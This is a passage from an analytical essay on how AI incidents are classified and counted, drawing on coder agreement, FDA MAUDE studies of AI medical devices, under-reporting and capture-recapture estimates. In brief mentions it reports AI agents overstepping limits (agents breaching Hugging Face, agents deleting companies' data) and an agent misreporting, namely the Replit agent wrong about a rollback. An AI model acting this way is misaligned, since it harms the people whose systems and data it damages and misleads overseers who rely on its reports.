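### When coders agree and are wrong

MIT told its reviewers to use only the reports in the database. This makes the comparison with the model fair, but a perfect score would show only that the model interprets press reports the way people do.

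Two coders who had only the hospital's statement that a nurse "entered the wrong weight" would probably both choose use error. If a log later showed that the hospital was mistaken, both coders would be wrong, but kappa would not reveal the error because it measures only agreement. Coders who had only Amazon's statement about Kiro would likewise tend to agree on "user error".

Coders often have only one side's account of an incident. *Getting the whole story* compared patients' complaints with hospital staff's own reports and checked its coding on 127 episodes of unsafe care. Patients and staff had both identified only 41 of these, so the coders had one side's account of the other 86. They still agreed fairly well on the broad type of problem in the staff reports, with an AC1 of 0.78, but that figure measures only how consistently they read what staff had written.

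Agreement between models is no more reliable, because models can make the same mistake. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* tests the software security group OWASP's list of security risks against incident records. Its author reviewed 1,200 incidents and overrode the models' consensus on 553 of them, or 46%. The models' agreement was therefore a poor guide to what a careful reader would conclude, even if some of the author's decisions were wrong. No second person checked those decisions, and many of the categories were ambiguous.

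Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, accept that some uncertainty in classifying incidents will remain. Better definitions and examples reduced but did not remove the differences between their annotators, partly because people bring different experiences to questions of harm. Some facts are also lost for good, for instance when nobody logged what the system did, and mandatory reporting would not recover them.

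A project can still test correctness on a small scale. It can pick incidents for which logs, a court record or an independent investigation later became available, have coders classify them from the first news stories alone, and compare the labels with the fuller evidence. This would give an error rate for labels based on early reports, which kappa does not measure. Well-investigated incidents are not typical, so the rate would be only a rough guide to the rest. Anthropic's security exercises would make a good test case, because coders who trusted the company's July account would have blamed the test setup and had to reconsider by September.

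### What classification does to an interaction

Revising a codebook to improve agreement can make it less accurate. A rule to record "use error" whenever a person was the last to touch the controls would be easy to apply and would produce a high kappa, but it would mislabel the case of the nurse whose screen hid the switch to children's doses. Coders can usually observe what a person did more easily than how the design led to it, so a reviser who cares only about kappa will tend to favour such rules.

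Jabin sees a similar tendency in classification itself in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (August 2026). In Jabin's example, a doctor orders a medicine on a hospital computer. Because of the screen's design and the demands of the work, the system accepts the same order twice, and someone catches the duplicate before it does harm. Depending on the scheme, a coder could file this as a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow problem or a software design problem.

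Each label captures one part of what happened. Even if a coder records all of them, the resulting list of separate factors doesn't show how the design and the work together produced the duplicate. Jabin calls this fragmentation. The record also tends to describe the moment of discovery and leave out the months of workarounds before it. If the same screen causes duplicates on ten wards, the database may contain ten apparently unrelated events.

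Jabin's other main concern is that these schemes make "use error" seem normal. If the form offers a choice between technical failure and use error, and the software did what its designers intended, coders will keep choosing use error, even if nobody blames the doctor. Managers who read the totals then order more training, the screen stays the same, and the next doctor makes the same mistake. Automating the coding would not help, in Jabin's view, because a language model that sorts reports into the same categories would apply the same simplifications on a larger scale.

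The essay presents no new data, so it cannot show how often these problems occur. Some of them also look easier to fix than Jabin allows. Coders could classify the duplicate order as an interaction failure instead of a "use error", and linked records can connect the ten wards. Jabin grants that such refinements help but argues that they only replace one limit with another. Jabin has a point, because the label "interaction failure" does not identify what interacted with what. Readers also need the list of contributing factors and a few sentences of plain narrative.

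Jabin wants to keep classification and calls it "indispensable" for surveillance, learning and governance. The essay advises reading classified data alongside methods that preserve the sequence and setting of events, such as interviews and detailed case studies. Someone compiling AI incidents can follow this advice most easily by keeping the original reports attached to every label, so that the next coder can disagree with the label if the reports don't support it.

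## What reports on AI medical devices show

For medical devices, readers can trace a classification from the raw reports to the published conclusion. American law requires manufacturers to report certain problems, the reports are public, and several teams have classified those that involve AI. In 2023, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney published the first systematic analysis of such reports. They sorted 266 reports from the FDA's MAUDE database into problems with the device and problems with its use. The reports covered 25 devices, all of which used machine learning, in which software learns its rules from data. The counts in this section include near misses and hazards as well as harm.

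### Finding and coding the reports

The FDA did not record which devices used machine learning, so the researchers built their own list of 508 devices from seven journal articles and a radiology society's database. They searched the FDA's MAUDE database for reports from January 2015 to October 2021, using approval numbers and the names of makers and products. They looked up consumer products by hand because members of the public often describe a device in their own words. They checked the approval documents and marketing of every device that appeared in a report, and dropped those that showed no signs of machine learning. Anyone repeating the search may need a different database, since the FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a system called AEMS in May 2026.

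This procedure finds devices that contain machine learning somewhere. It does not establish that the machine learning had anything to do with the event.

Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, hospitals and other facilities wrote 11, and 14 were voluntary. Two researchers classified each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third researcher where necessary. They assigned each report one contributing problem, either the root cause the reporter identified or the most significant factor leading to the event. The article gives no kappa, so readers cannot tell how often the two initially disagreed.

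### What the reports describe

The researchers found harm in 43 reports (16%), near misses in 11 (4%) and hazards in 175 (66%). The other 37 include events that disrupted care without hurting anyone. The study's abstract gives the share of such events as 9% of all reports, and *From model failure to system harm*, a later article on AI safety in healthcare, repeats that figure, but the results section lists only eight (3%).

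Most reports (248, or 93%) involved device problems, and 18 (7%) involved use problems. The next table divides them by where the problem arose.

| Where the problem arose | Group | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data going into the device | Device | 218 | A scan stops halfway |
| The device's own processing | Device | 28 | Software calculates a higher insulin dose than expected |
| The device's output | Device | 1 | A program freezes while displaying images |
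| The user's input or settings | Use | 11 | Staff position a patient wrongly for radiotherapy |
| Use against the device's indications | Use | 7 | Staff give the recommended insulin without the recommended carbohydrate |

(The rows add up to 265, so one device problem is missing from the published breakdown.)

The largest group contains 218 of the 266 reports (82%). In 203 of those 218, the device captured no data at all, rather than bad data. Most of the causes were mechanical or electrical. Parts broke, machines overheated or would not switch on, and the arm that holds the X-ray equipment moved without a command. One mammography device accounts for 184 of the 266 reports.

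"Device problem" is therefore a much wider category than AI failure. Only 25 reports, about 9%, mainly concerned an error by an algorithm. An X-ray arm that strikes a patient is a faulty device, but it would have struck her even if the machine had contained no AI. Many of these reports would not count as AI incidents. It would be wrong to cite the 93% as the share of incidents in which the AI failed.

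The 7% is just as fragile. Without the mammography device, 82 reports remain, and up to 18 of them, or 22%, are use problems.

### The relative risk of harm

The study's most striking claim is that use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm.

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

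The relative risk is one share divided by the other:

(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (33 ÷ 248) = 0.556 ÷ 0.133 = about 4.2

The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 7, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for any relevant events that were never reported to the FDA.

The ratio gives the probability that a filed report describes harm, not the probability that a patient is harmed. Device problems account for 33 of the 43 harmful events, so the ratio does not mean that users caused most of the harm.

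Excluding the mammography device, which was involved in 26 of the harmful events, barely changes the result. In one of those events, incorrectly entered data led to biopsy markers being put in the wrong place, which was presumably a use problem. If that was the device's only use problem, the remaining reports include 17 use problems, 9 of them harmful, and 65 device problems, 8 of them harmful. The proportion that were harmful is then 4.3 times as high for use problems as for device problems.

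The definition of harm affects the ratio more. In 23 of the 43 harmful events, the harm was additional exposure to X-rays, typically because a scan had failed and staff had to repeat it. The study counts these events as harm, just as it counts deaths. If all 23 were device problems and a stricter coder did not count them as harm, device problems would have caused harm in only 10 of 248 reports, and the ratio would rise to about 14.

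### Harmless use problems that nobody reported

Missing reports could push the ratio in the other direction. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. But if a technician chooses the wrong setting, notices and corrects it, the device has not malfunctioned and the patient is unhurt, so the manufacturer may have no duty to report the event and will probably never hear of it. The reports could easily include most harmless device problems but few harmless use problems.

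If 40 harmless use problems had gone unreported, 10 of 58 use problems (17%) would have been harmful, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3. If 57 had gone unreported, the difference would disappear. These unreported counts are hypothetical, but 40 is fewer than two events per device over almost seven years.

Harmful use problems can also go unreported. If ten had, there would be 20 harmful cases among 68 use problems, and the ratio would be about 2.2. Even the reports companies must file have gaps. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a study of medical devices in general, which found that incomplete, inaccurate and late information had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

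The researchers acknowledge that reporters favour striking events and that the sample may not be representative. They also note that earlier research on health software found proportionally more human factors problems among harmful events, which makes the direction of the result plausible. The figure of 4.2 fairly describes these 266 reports, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much more dangerous use problems are.

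### Where the interaction failures went

The coders had two groups to choose from, so they had to put every interaction failure into one of them.

In one report, someone planning a patient's radiotherapy from home during the pandemic, apparently on a laptop with a small screen, clicked on a function by accident and moved the target area. A reviewer later approved the plan without noticing the change, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The report mentions no adverse consequences for the patient. The study classifies this as a use problem, which is reasonable with only two classes to choose from, because a person made the click. But a coder who could also choose interaction failure would ask whether the program highlighted the change or required confirmation, and whether the reviewer could see the original target. If it did neither and the reviewer could not, interaction failure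 is the better label, because two people missed an error that the program made hard to see.

The reports seldom contain that information, because most came from manufacturers explaining their own products. One manufacturer called an incident "a result of user error". Another wrote that "the system and software functioned as designed" and that the event was related to use error. The second statement may well be true, but the design could have led the user into the mistake, as it may have with the home EKG. The coders gave weight to the cause the reporter had identified, so a manufacturer's explanation could determine how an incident was classified.

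The Macquarie researchers criticise such replies for appearing to dismiss the device's contribution. They also found a better reply in two reports, where a maker of radiotherapy planning software stated that its product had worked as designed but that "usability improvements will be considered". A coder can use this as evidence of a contributing factor, even when the main category remains use error.

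Some of the device problems may also be interaction failures. The study lists wrongly positioned surgical screws under algorithm errors. In one such case, a screw breached the bone of a patient's spine, although the guidance system was working within its specifications, according to the report. If that is right, this was probably not a system failure. Correcting the 93% and the 7% to account for interaction failures would require someone to reread the reports, and many would lack the necessary details.

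### Whether the AI played any part

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024, *npj Digital Medicine*) asked whether AI could have contributed to the events described in 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that it potentially had in 108 reports (25%). Another 148 (34%) had too little information to tell, which leaves 173 with no apparent AI contribution.

The AI's share is between 25%, if it contributed to none of the unclear cases, and 60%, if it contributed to all of them. The Macquarie study used only two categories, with no "undetermined" category for such reports.

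Another difficulty is deciding which products count as AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyses 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, including 319 on a system for identifying microbes and 275 on the Dario blood glucose meter. No other product type in the paper's table has more than 101 reports, so the collection cannot include the mammography device with 184 reports. The Macquarie researchers had also found many reports on blood glucose meters, but excluded them because the approval documents showed no sign of machine learning.

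Two teams thus searched the same database for the same kind of device, but each team's collection was dominated by products that the other did not include. Comparing their percentages therefore requires comparing their device lists first. The headline figures also need checking. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product types in their own table account for only 82%.

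Few reports concern stand-alone software, where an AI contribution would be easier to separate from mechanical faults. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* lists ten types of such software, covering 244 authorised products, with no adverse event reports or recalls. That count looks doubtful for at least one type, software that flags urgent scans, because Babic and colleagues list two reports for it. It is also hard to believe that nearly all of this software has worked without a reportable error.

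### Misleading event types

Each MAUDE report has an event type, usually malfunction, injury or death, which looks like a classification of failures. In Babic and colleagues' collection, 857 reports (91%) are malfunctions, 84 are injuries and 2 are deaths. Other counts are similar. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 458 malfunctions among 489 events (94%), and *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that about 92% of more than 1,460 events were malfunctions. All three counts rest on reports made under the same rules, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

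Babic and colleagues read the descriptions and found that the event type could be badly misleading. In both death reports, the spouse of a Dario meter user had told the company that the user had died. One report states that the death was unrelated to the device, and the other contains no indication that the device was involved. The FDA reserves the "death" event type for deaths that the reporter believes the device caused or may have caused, so both labels appear to be wrong.

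Babic and colleagues' example of a wrongly labelled injury is less convincing. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a product that simulates blood flow in the heart. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the result had been a false negative. The manufacturer traced it to an analyst's mistake and found no fault in the software. Babic and colleagues object to the label "injury" because the device did not cause the injury. But the reporting rules explicitly include user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, so "injury" can correctly describe what happened to the patient, though it is not a finding about the cause.

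A coder classifying the HeartFlow case by cause would need to know who the analyst worked for. If the analysis was part of HeartFlow's service, the hospital received a wrong result from the system it bought, and system failure is arguably the right category. If the analyst worked for the hospital, the case looks more like a use error.

The "malfunction" label causes the most trouble because it is so common. It appears on 231 of the Dario reports, yet Babic and colleagues found that the user was blamed in many of them, in one case for using expired test strips. Babic and colleagues do not give a count, so these cases cannot be subtracted from the total, but the 91% is clearly not the share of system failures. It also differs from the Macquarie study's 93%, which came from researchers reading the reports. In the Macquarie sample, 238 reports have the malfunction label, and the researchers classified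 248 as device problems.

Some failures never produce a report to classify. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is demonstrably wrong, because an 80% chance allows for healthy patients. Finding the error requires comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole group, but MAUDE collects events one at a time. In another example, a program correctly calculates a patient's risk but displays it as log odds, a scale that most people cannot easily convert to a probability. Doctors could repeatedly misread the result without any malfunction to report. This would be an interaction failure, but the counts in this section would not include it.

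### Recalls and problem codes

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the same reports by looking at what later happened to the products. Of 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, 43 (4.8%) had been recalled. A recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market.

For each device, the researchers recorded every one of the international regulators' problem codes that had appeared in MAUDE or in safety notices from 18 European countries, so a device could have several codes. Two of the researchers coded the European notices independently and reached a kappa of 0.80.

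| Problem reported | Devices with the problem | Of these, recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| Computer software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| Human-device interface | 7 | 4 (57%) |

After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with usage problems had 3.3 times the hazard (rate over time) of recall, with a 95% interval of 0.97 to 10.7. For devices with insufficient information, the estimate was 3.1 times, with an interval of 0.90 to 12.9. Both results are compatible with no difference and with a very large one.

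The claim in the article's summary that use-related deviations "most often triggered recalls" is too strong. Twelve recalled devices had a usage code and eleven had a software code. The study also recorded only whether a problem had appeared by August 2024, so the problem could have appeared after the recall or been unrelated to it.

There is firmer evidence that makers recall products with hardware more often than stand-alone software. They recalled 29 of 239 products that combined software with a physical device (12%) and 14 of 664 stand-alone programs (2%). The adjusted hazard of recall was about 4.5 times as high for the combined products, with an interval from 1.9 to 10.7. This fits the Macquarie study, in which most of the reports involved machinery. Hardware may fail more often, or its failures may be easier to notice.

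Reporters can file some interaction failures under the interface code, but they had used it for only seven devices. Makers write most of the reports, so the low count may reflect how they choose codes as much as how well their interfaces work.

### What ECRI asks hospitals to report

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, widened its problem reporting network, which has collected reports on medical technology since 1972, to cover AI explicitly. ECRI now asks clinicians and hospitals to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or introduced risk, including suspected errors caught before they reached a patient. The network covers AI tools as well as medical devices, so a hospital can report a faulty note-taking program or chatbot.

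ECRI's reporting service addresses two weaknesses of the MAUDE studies. ECRI welcomes reports of harmless events, so a comparison of use problems and device problems would be more likely to include both. Its clinical and engineering experts also investigate the reports and send their findings to the person who submitted them, so the maker's explanation need not be the only one. The service is free and confidential. Confidentiality should encourage candour, but it may also prevent outside coders from checking ECRI's conclusions against the original reports.

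ECRI describes the new pathway as one for AI-related errors, incorrect outputs and unsafe AI behaviour, and this wording could still skew reports toward system failures. A nurse who misread a correct output might not think any of these applied. Asking explicitly for reports of confusing screens and mistakes in using AI would make it clearer that these events should be reported too.

People also have to recognise a problem before they can report it. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are impressions from a small group, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but the proportion who were unsure suggests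 that many problems will never be reported.

The network had begun to receive AI reports by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. He said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable. Measuring a device's performance over time could reveal the miscalibrated program in Babic and colleagues' example, which individual reports are unlikely to reveal, even taken together.

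## Correcting the counts for reporting bias

ECRI's network may collect events that never reach MAUDE, but every reporting system misses some. The number of reports in a class depends on how often such incidents happen and how often someone notices one, connects it with the AI and reports it. If people report one class more readily than another, the class with more reports may not be the more common one.

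Suppose AI programs in hospitals are involved in 1,000 system failures and 1,000 interaction failures in a year. People report 10% of the system failures, because an absurd output is easy to spot. They report only 2% of the interaction failures, because a nurse who was misled by a screen may never find out. The database then receives 100 reports of system failures and 20 of interaction failures, so an even split looks like 83% system failures and 17% interaction failures.

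An analyst who knew the reporting rates could undo this by dividing each count by its rate, since 100 ÷ 0.10 and 20 ÷ 0.02 both equal 1,000. The rates for AI incidents are unknown, but research on drugs and devices gives some idea of how low and uneven they could be.

### How much goes unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the drug reactions that researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

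Even serious drug reactions mostly go unreported. In five studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, so doctors were about four times as likely to report a serious reaction as a reaction of any kind. But in five hospital studies, 95% of the more serious reactions went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme.

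Some kinds of incident are reported at high rates. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's database. Most of those reports come from one central system, and at least ten other systems also contribute. These collisions are also easy to recognise, which is seldom true of interaction failures.

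Under-reporting probably hides interaction failures and overreliance more than system failures. A doctor who sends a faulty AI draft without noticing the error can't report it. People who make use errors are more often aware of them, but may prefer not to report them.

### When publicity brings in reports

In 2017 a new formula of Levothyrox, a thyroid drug, went on sale in France amid wide media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, and most of the reports concerned the new formula. At the monitoring centre in Nice, Levothyrox accounted for 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that researchers reviewed. Only the inactive ingredients had changed, and the researchers found no pharmacological explanation for the surge.

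Television had a similar effect in New Zealand after patients switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage, about 26 after print stories and 79 during the four months of television coverage. Some of the increase may have been nocebo effects, which are real symptoms that arise because people expect harm, so publicity may have made more people ill as well as leading more of them to report.

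Official warnings usually seem to affect reporting less. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined FDA alerts using FAERS, the agency's database of adverse event reports. For 43 drugs, it compared reports after the real alert with those after a sham alert, a date 15 months earlier when there was no alert. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, and rose by at least half after seven of each.

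That comparison is not quite fair, because a drug may still be gaining users at the earlier date, which would raise the sham figures. Most of the authors also worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., which presumably had an interest in showing that the data were usable. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that every warning causes a large rise in reports, although Hoffman and colleagues did find a clear jump for a few drugs.

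After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, as Matias and Zhang note. Those incidents were real, so the publicity made the record more complete. It also made the trend harder to interpret, because part of any rise in recorded system failures that autumn came from people looking for them. Publicity raises the count of whichever class it concerns, so a scandal about careless users would raise the count of use errors.

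### When a product is no longer new

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how reports on seven anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain peaked in the second year after approval and then declined. Newer data mostly do not show this "Weber effect", though textbooks still cite it. *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014) followed 62 drugs and found that reports typically rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Reports declined significantly after the second year for only six of the 42 drugs with enough data. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) found that none of 15 drugs used in cancer care matched Weber's pattern exactly.

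So an analyst should not apply a standard correction for product age to AI incidents. Weber's explanation for the curve is more useful than the curve. He attributed the decline to doctors no longer reporting mild reactions, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. Press coverage of AI incidents could decline in a similar way. Reporters will cover the first lawyer who cites a case invented by a chatbot, but they may not cover the hundredth, even if chatbots invent cases just as often.

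This bias would hide familiar system failures. It could also hide overreliance, because journalists may have moved on to a newer product by the time users trust a system too much.

### Counting one event twice

Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, define duplicates as multiple reports of the same event in the same patient, involving the same product at the same time. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a duplicate rate of 2.5% for the World Health Organization's database between 2000 and 2010, but 5% for deaths and 11% for reports taken from published literature. In FAERS, between 66% and 87% of the literature reports from early 2021 were duplicates.

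AI incident databases can have the same problem as those literature reports, because many outlets may retell one event. Only about 3% of the records that Wang and colleagues retrieved were duplicates, so the databases' editors seem to catch most of them. Double counting is a greater risk for someone who counts news stories or combines several databases. It inflates the counts of the incidents that attract the most coverage, which are often dramatic system failures. Removing duplicates too eagerly leads to undercounting, since similar AI agents can delete two companies' data in the same month.

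### Interested reporters and hindsight

Manufacturers write most reports on AI devices, and their interests can affect both what they report and how they explain it. Wei and Heim (2026, published version) describe car makers that denied that defects existed, or that the defects concerned safety, when the American road safety regulator had not made clear which defect documents they had to hand over. One of the companies later recalled cars for exactly the problems the regulator had identified.

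Journalists have a different incentive, because "rogue AI" makes a better headline than a confusing permissions screen. These pressures do not fully cancel out, so a database built from developers' reports could understate system failures, and one built from headlines could overstate them.

Hindsight is different because it can change the label on an incident that everyone agrees happened. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* does not list it, perhaps because someone who reports a rash does not have to judge what the patient should have noticed. A coder has to make that judgment about the user, and knowing that the Replit agent was wrong about the rollback makes it easier to call Lemkin careless for believing it. Hindsight therefore tends to inflate the count of use errors.

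A project could measure the effect of hindsight by giving half its coders only the facts up to the moment of harm and the other half the full account. If the second group chose "use error" more often, the difference would be an estimate of that effect. The drawback is that the project would have to edit each report so that it doesn't reveal the outcome.

### Giving a range when the rates are unknown

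The correction in the hospital example requires two reporting rates, but the split between the classes depends only on the ratio between them. Let *k* be the number of times likelier people are to report a system failure than an interaction failure. With 100 and 20 reports:

interaction failures' true share = 20*k* ÷ (100 + 20*k*)

| How much likelier people are to report a system failure (*k*) | True share of interaction failures |
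|---|---|
| Half as likely (0.5) | 9% |
| Equally likely (1) | 17% |
| Twice as likely (2) | 29% |
| Five times as likely (5) | 50% |
| Ten times as likely (10) | 67% |

System failures have five times as many reports as interaction failures, so interaction failures are the more common class if people are more than five times as likely to report a system failure. An analyst who considers any ratio of reporting rates from 1 to 10 plausible should publish a range of 17% to 67% for the share of interaction failures. This range is wide, but publishing only 17% would assume that people are equally likely to report both classes.

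Estimating how many incidents happened requires the reporting rates themselves. Suppose people report between 5% and 20% of system failures and between 1% and 5% of interaction failures. The 100 reports then represent 500 to 2,000 system failures, and the 20 reports represent 400 to 2,000 interaction failures. If any combination of these rates is possible, interaction failures make up between 17% and 80% of the total.

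The analyst should explain the choice of range because it is a judgement. The general practice studies found a fourfold difference between serious reactions and all reactions, which suggests that a ratio of four or five is plausible. However, those studies compared degrees of severity, and nobody has shown that causes of AI incidents differ by the same amount.

Readers can calculate a tipping point for published counts too. Li and colleagues recorded 198 cases of malicious use and 23 of improper use, a ratio of 8.6. Improper use would actually be more common if a malicious case were more than 8.6 times as likely to enter the databases as an improper one. That seems quite possible, because a faked video of a celebrity attracts much more coverage than an office worker who fails to check a chatbot's answer.

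### Databases that depend on the press and volunteers

The AIID and AIAAIC use press reports and also accept submissions from the public, which the AIID tries to encourage with a leaderboard, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Wei and Heim note that most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society, meaning groups outside government and business.

Volunteers find incidents that companies would not disclose, but their interests influence what they look for. If one contributor starts collecting deepfakes, the database will contain more misuse even if misuse has not increased. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, so the record depends on affected people coming forward. But someone rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program was involved.

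The databases overlap surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AIID, and found only six in both. The two lists therefore contain 30 different incidents, and a researcher who used only the AIID would have missed 14 of them. (Both databases include near misses.)

### Estimating what both databases missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. For example, they might catch 20 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 16 fish and find that six are marked. Since six is 37.5% of the second catch, the 20 marked fish are probably about 37.5% of all the fish in the pond, which gives a total of about 53.

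For two databases, the calculation is:

estimated total = incidents in the first × incidents in the second ÷ incidents in both

20 × 16 ÷ 6 = about 53

Of these 53 agent incidents, the databases found 30 between them, and both missed about 23. The estimate of 53 is sensitive to small changes because it depends on so few matches. Two more matches would have lowered it to 40, and two fewer would have raised it to 80.

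The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. That assumption fails here because both databases rely on news reports. Suppose 200 agent incidents happened and newspapers covered 53. If each database drew at random from those 53, the calculation would give about 53, missing the other 147. Famous cases are also more likely to enter both databases, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further. The result is therefore best read as a low estimate.

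A comparison of these two lists could also overestimate the total, because it would miss a match if AIAAIC used the word "agent" in a title and the AIID described the same event without it. Analysts should match incidents by company, date and harm as well as by title. They would learn more from a source that does not rely on the press, such as court filings or confidential hospital reports. With enough incidents, they could also repeat the calculation for each class to see whether the databases miss more interaction failures than system failures.

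### What automated monitors miss

Unlike outsiders, developers can use data from the software that monitors their services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

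Part of the reason is that the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service. These track things like failed requests and slow responses, but a generative model can return a bad answer without any technical error. Chen and colleagues found such invalid outputs in 14.5% of the serious incidents they studied in depth, and observed that users often discovered them.

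A count that relied on monitors would overrepresent crashes and delays relative to bad answers, although all are system failures. It would probably miss an even larger share of interaction failures, because every technical measurement can look normal when, for example, a program displays a correct dose in a misleading way.

The 38.3% figure is limited evidence about harm because it comes from one company, Microsoft, which counts any significant service fault as an incident, including slow responses that hurt nobody. The figure also covers only detected incidents, so it cannot show how many incidents people and monitors both missed. People's reports are still worth keeping as monitoring improves, since 6.6% of them were false alarms, compared with 11.0% for the monitors.

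### What would improve the counts

Exposure figures, which measure how much people use a product, help analysts avoid mistaking increased use for increased danger. Arora and colleagues could estimate sales for seven of the drugs they studied. For five of these, reports rose in the second year, but reports per thousand units sold fell. The counts alone would have suggested that these five drugs were becoming more dangerous.

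Dividing the number of reports by usage requires a unit of usage, which can be hard to choose. *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility* covers 1,016 MAUDE reports on magnetic rods that surgeons implant in children's spines. The maker did not provide the number of patients, so the researchers estimated 6,000, or about one report for every six children. But most children have two rods, so there was about one report for every 12 rods. For an AI agent, the unit could be users, tasks or individual actions, and a company could choose the one that makes its product look safest. Usage figures are also commercially sensitive. Dividing by them doesn't correct for under-reporting, so the result is a reporting rate rather than a failure rate.

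Confidential reporting can bring in events that people would otherwise hide. NASA runs such a system for American aviation, where it has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use them for enforcement. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

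Copying this design may not produce the same result. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later withdrew. AI developers compete fiercely and may be just as reluctant to join. As with ECRI's network, confidentiality may also prevent outsiders from checking the labels and victims from using the reports to hold anyone responsible.

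Near-miss reporting would supply the harmless events that were missing from the comparison of use problems and device problems in MAUDE. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only harmful events would have excluded most of those reports. Accepting harmless events would mean more reports to review, especially if people use the system for ordinary product complaints.

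The first explanation of an incident may reflect the interests of whoever supplied it, a problem that independent investigation addresses. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate the companies involved, and it lets outside experts and interested parties take part. Wei and Heim argue that these features make companies more willing to cooperate, but their argument does not show how many wrong labels the board corrects.

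Investigations are slow and expensive, so no AI body could investigate every incident. Investigating only the most dramatic cases would add another bias. A better use of a limited budget is to also investigate a random sample from each class and use the share of wrong labels in each sample to correct the totals.

Recording who assigned each label is the easiest remedy, since it needs only one field in the database. Each FDA drug report marks one drug as the "primary suspect", but researchers disagree about who chooses it. Hoffman and colleagues write that the person submitting the report does, while Arora and colleagues write that the choice is made later, when the database processes the case. Without knowing whose judgement a label represents, researchers cannot adjust for that person's interests. For AI incidents, the field should distinguish the developer, the deployer, the user, the journalist,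 the database editor and the classifying program. An analyst could then check whether "use error" is more common in developers' reports than in everyone else's, although the field does not itself remove any bias.

### Which comparisons raw counts can support

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that reports of drug reactions alone cannot establish cause, rank products by risk or show how often a reaction occurs. It allows exceptions when there are good data on how widely a product is used or on background rates. It also cites a review of 100 published studies, many of which overstated their results, notably in their abstracts.

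| Question about AI incidents | What raw counts can support |
|---|---|
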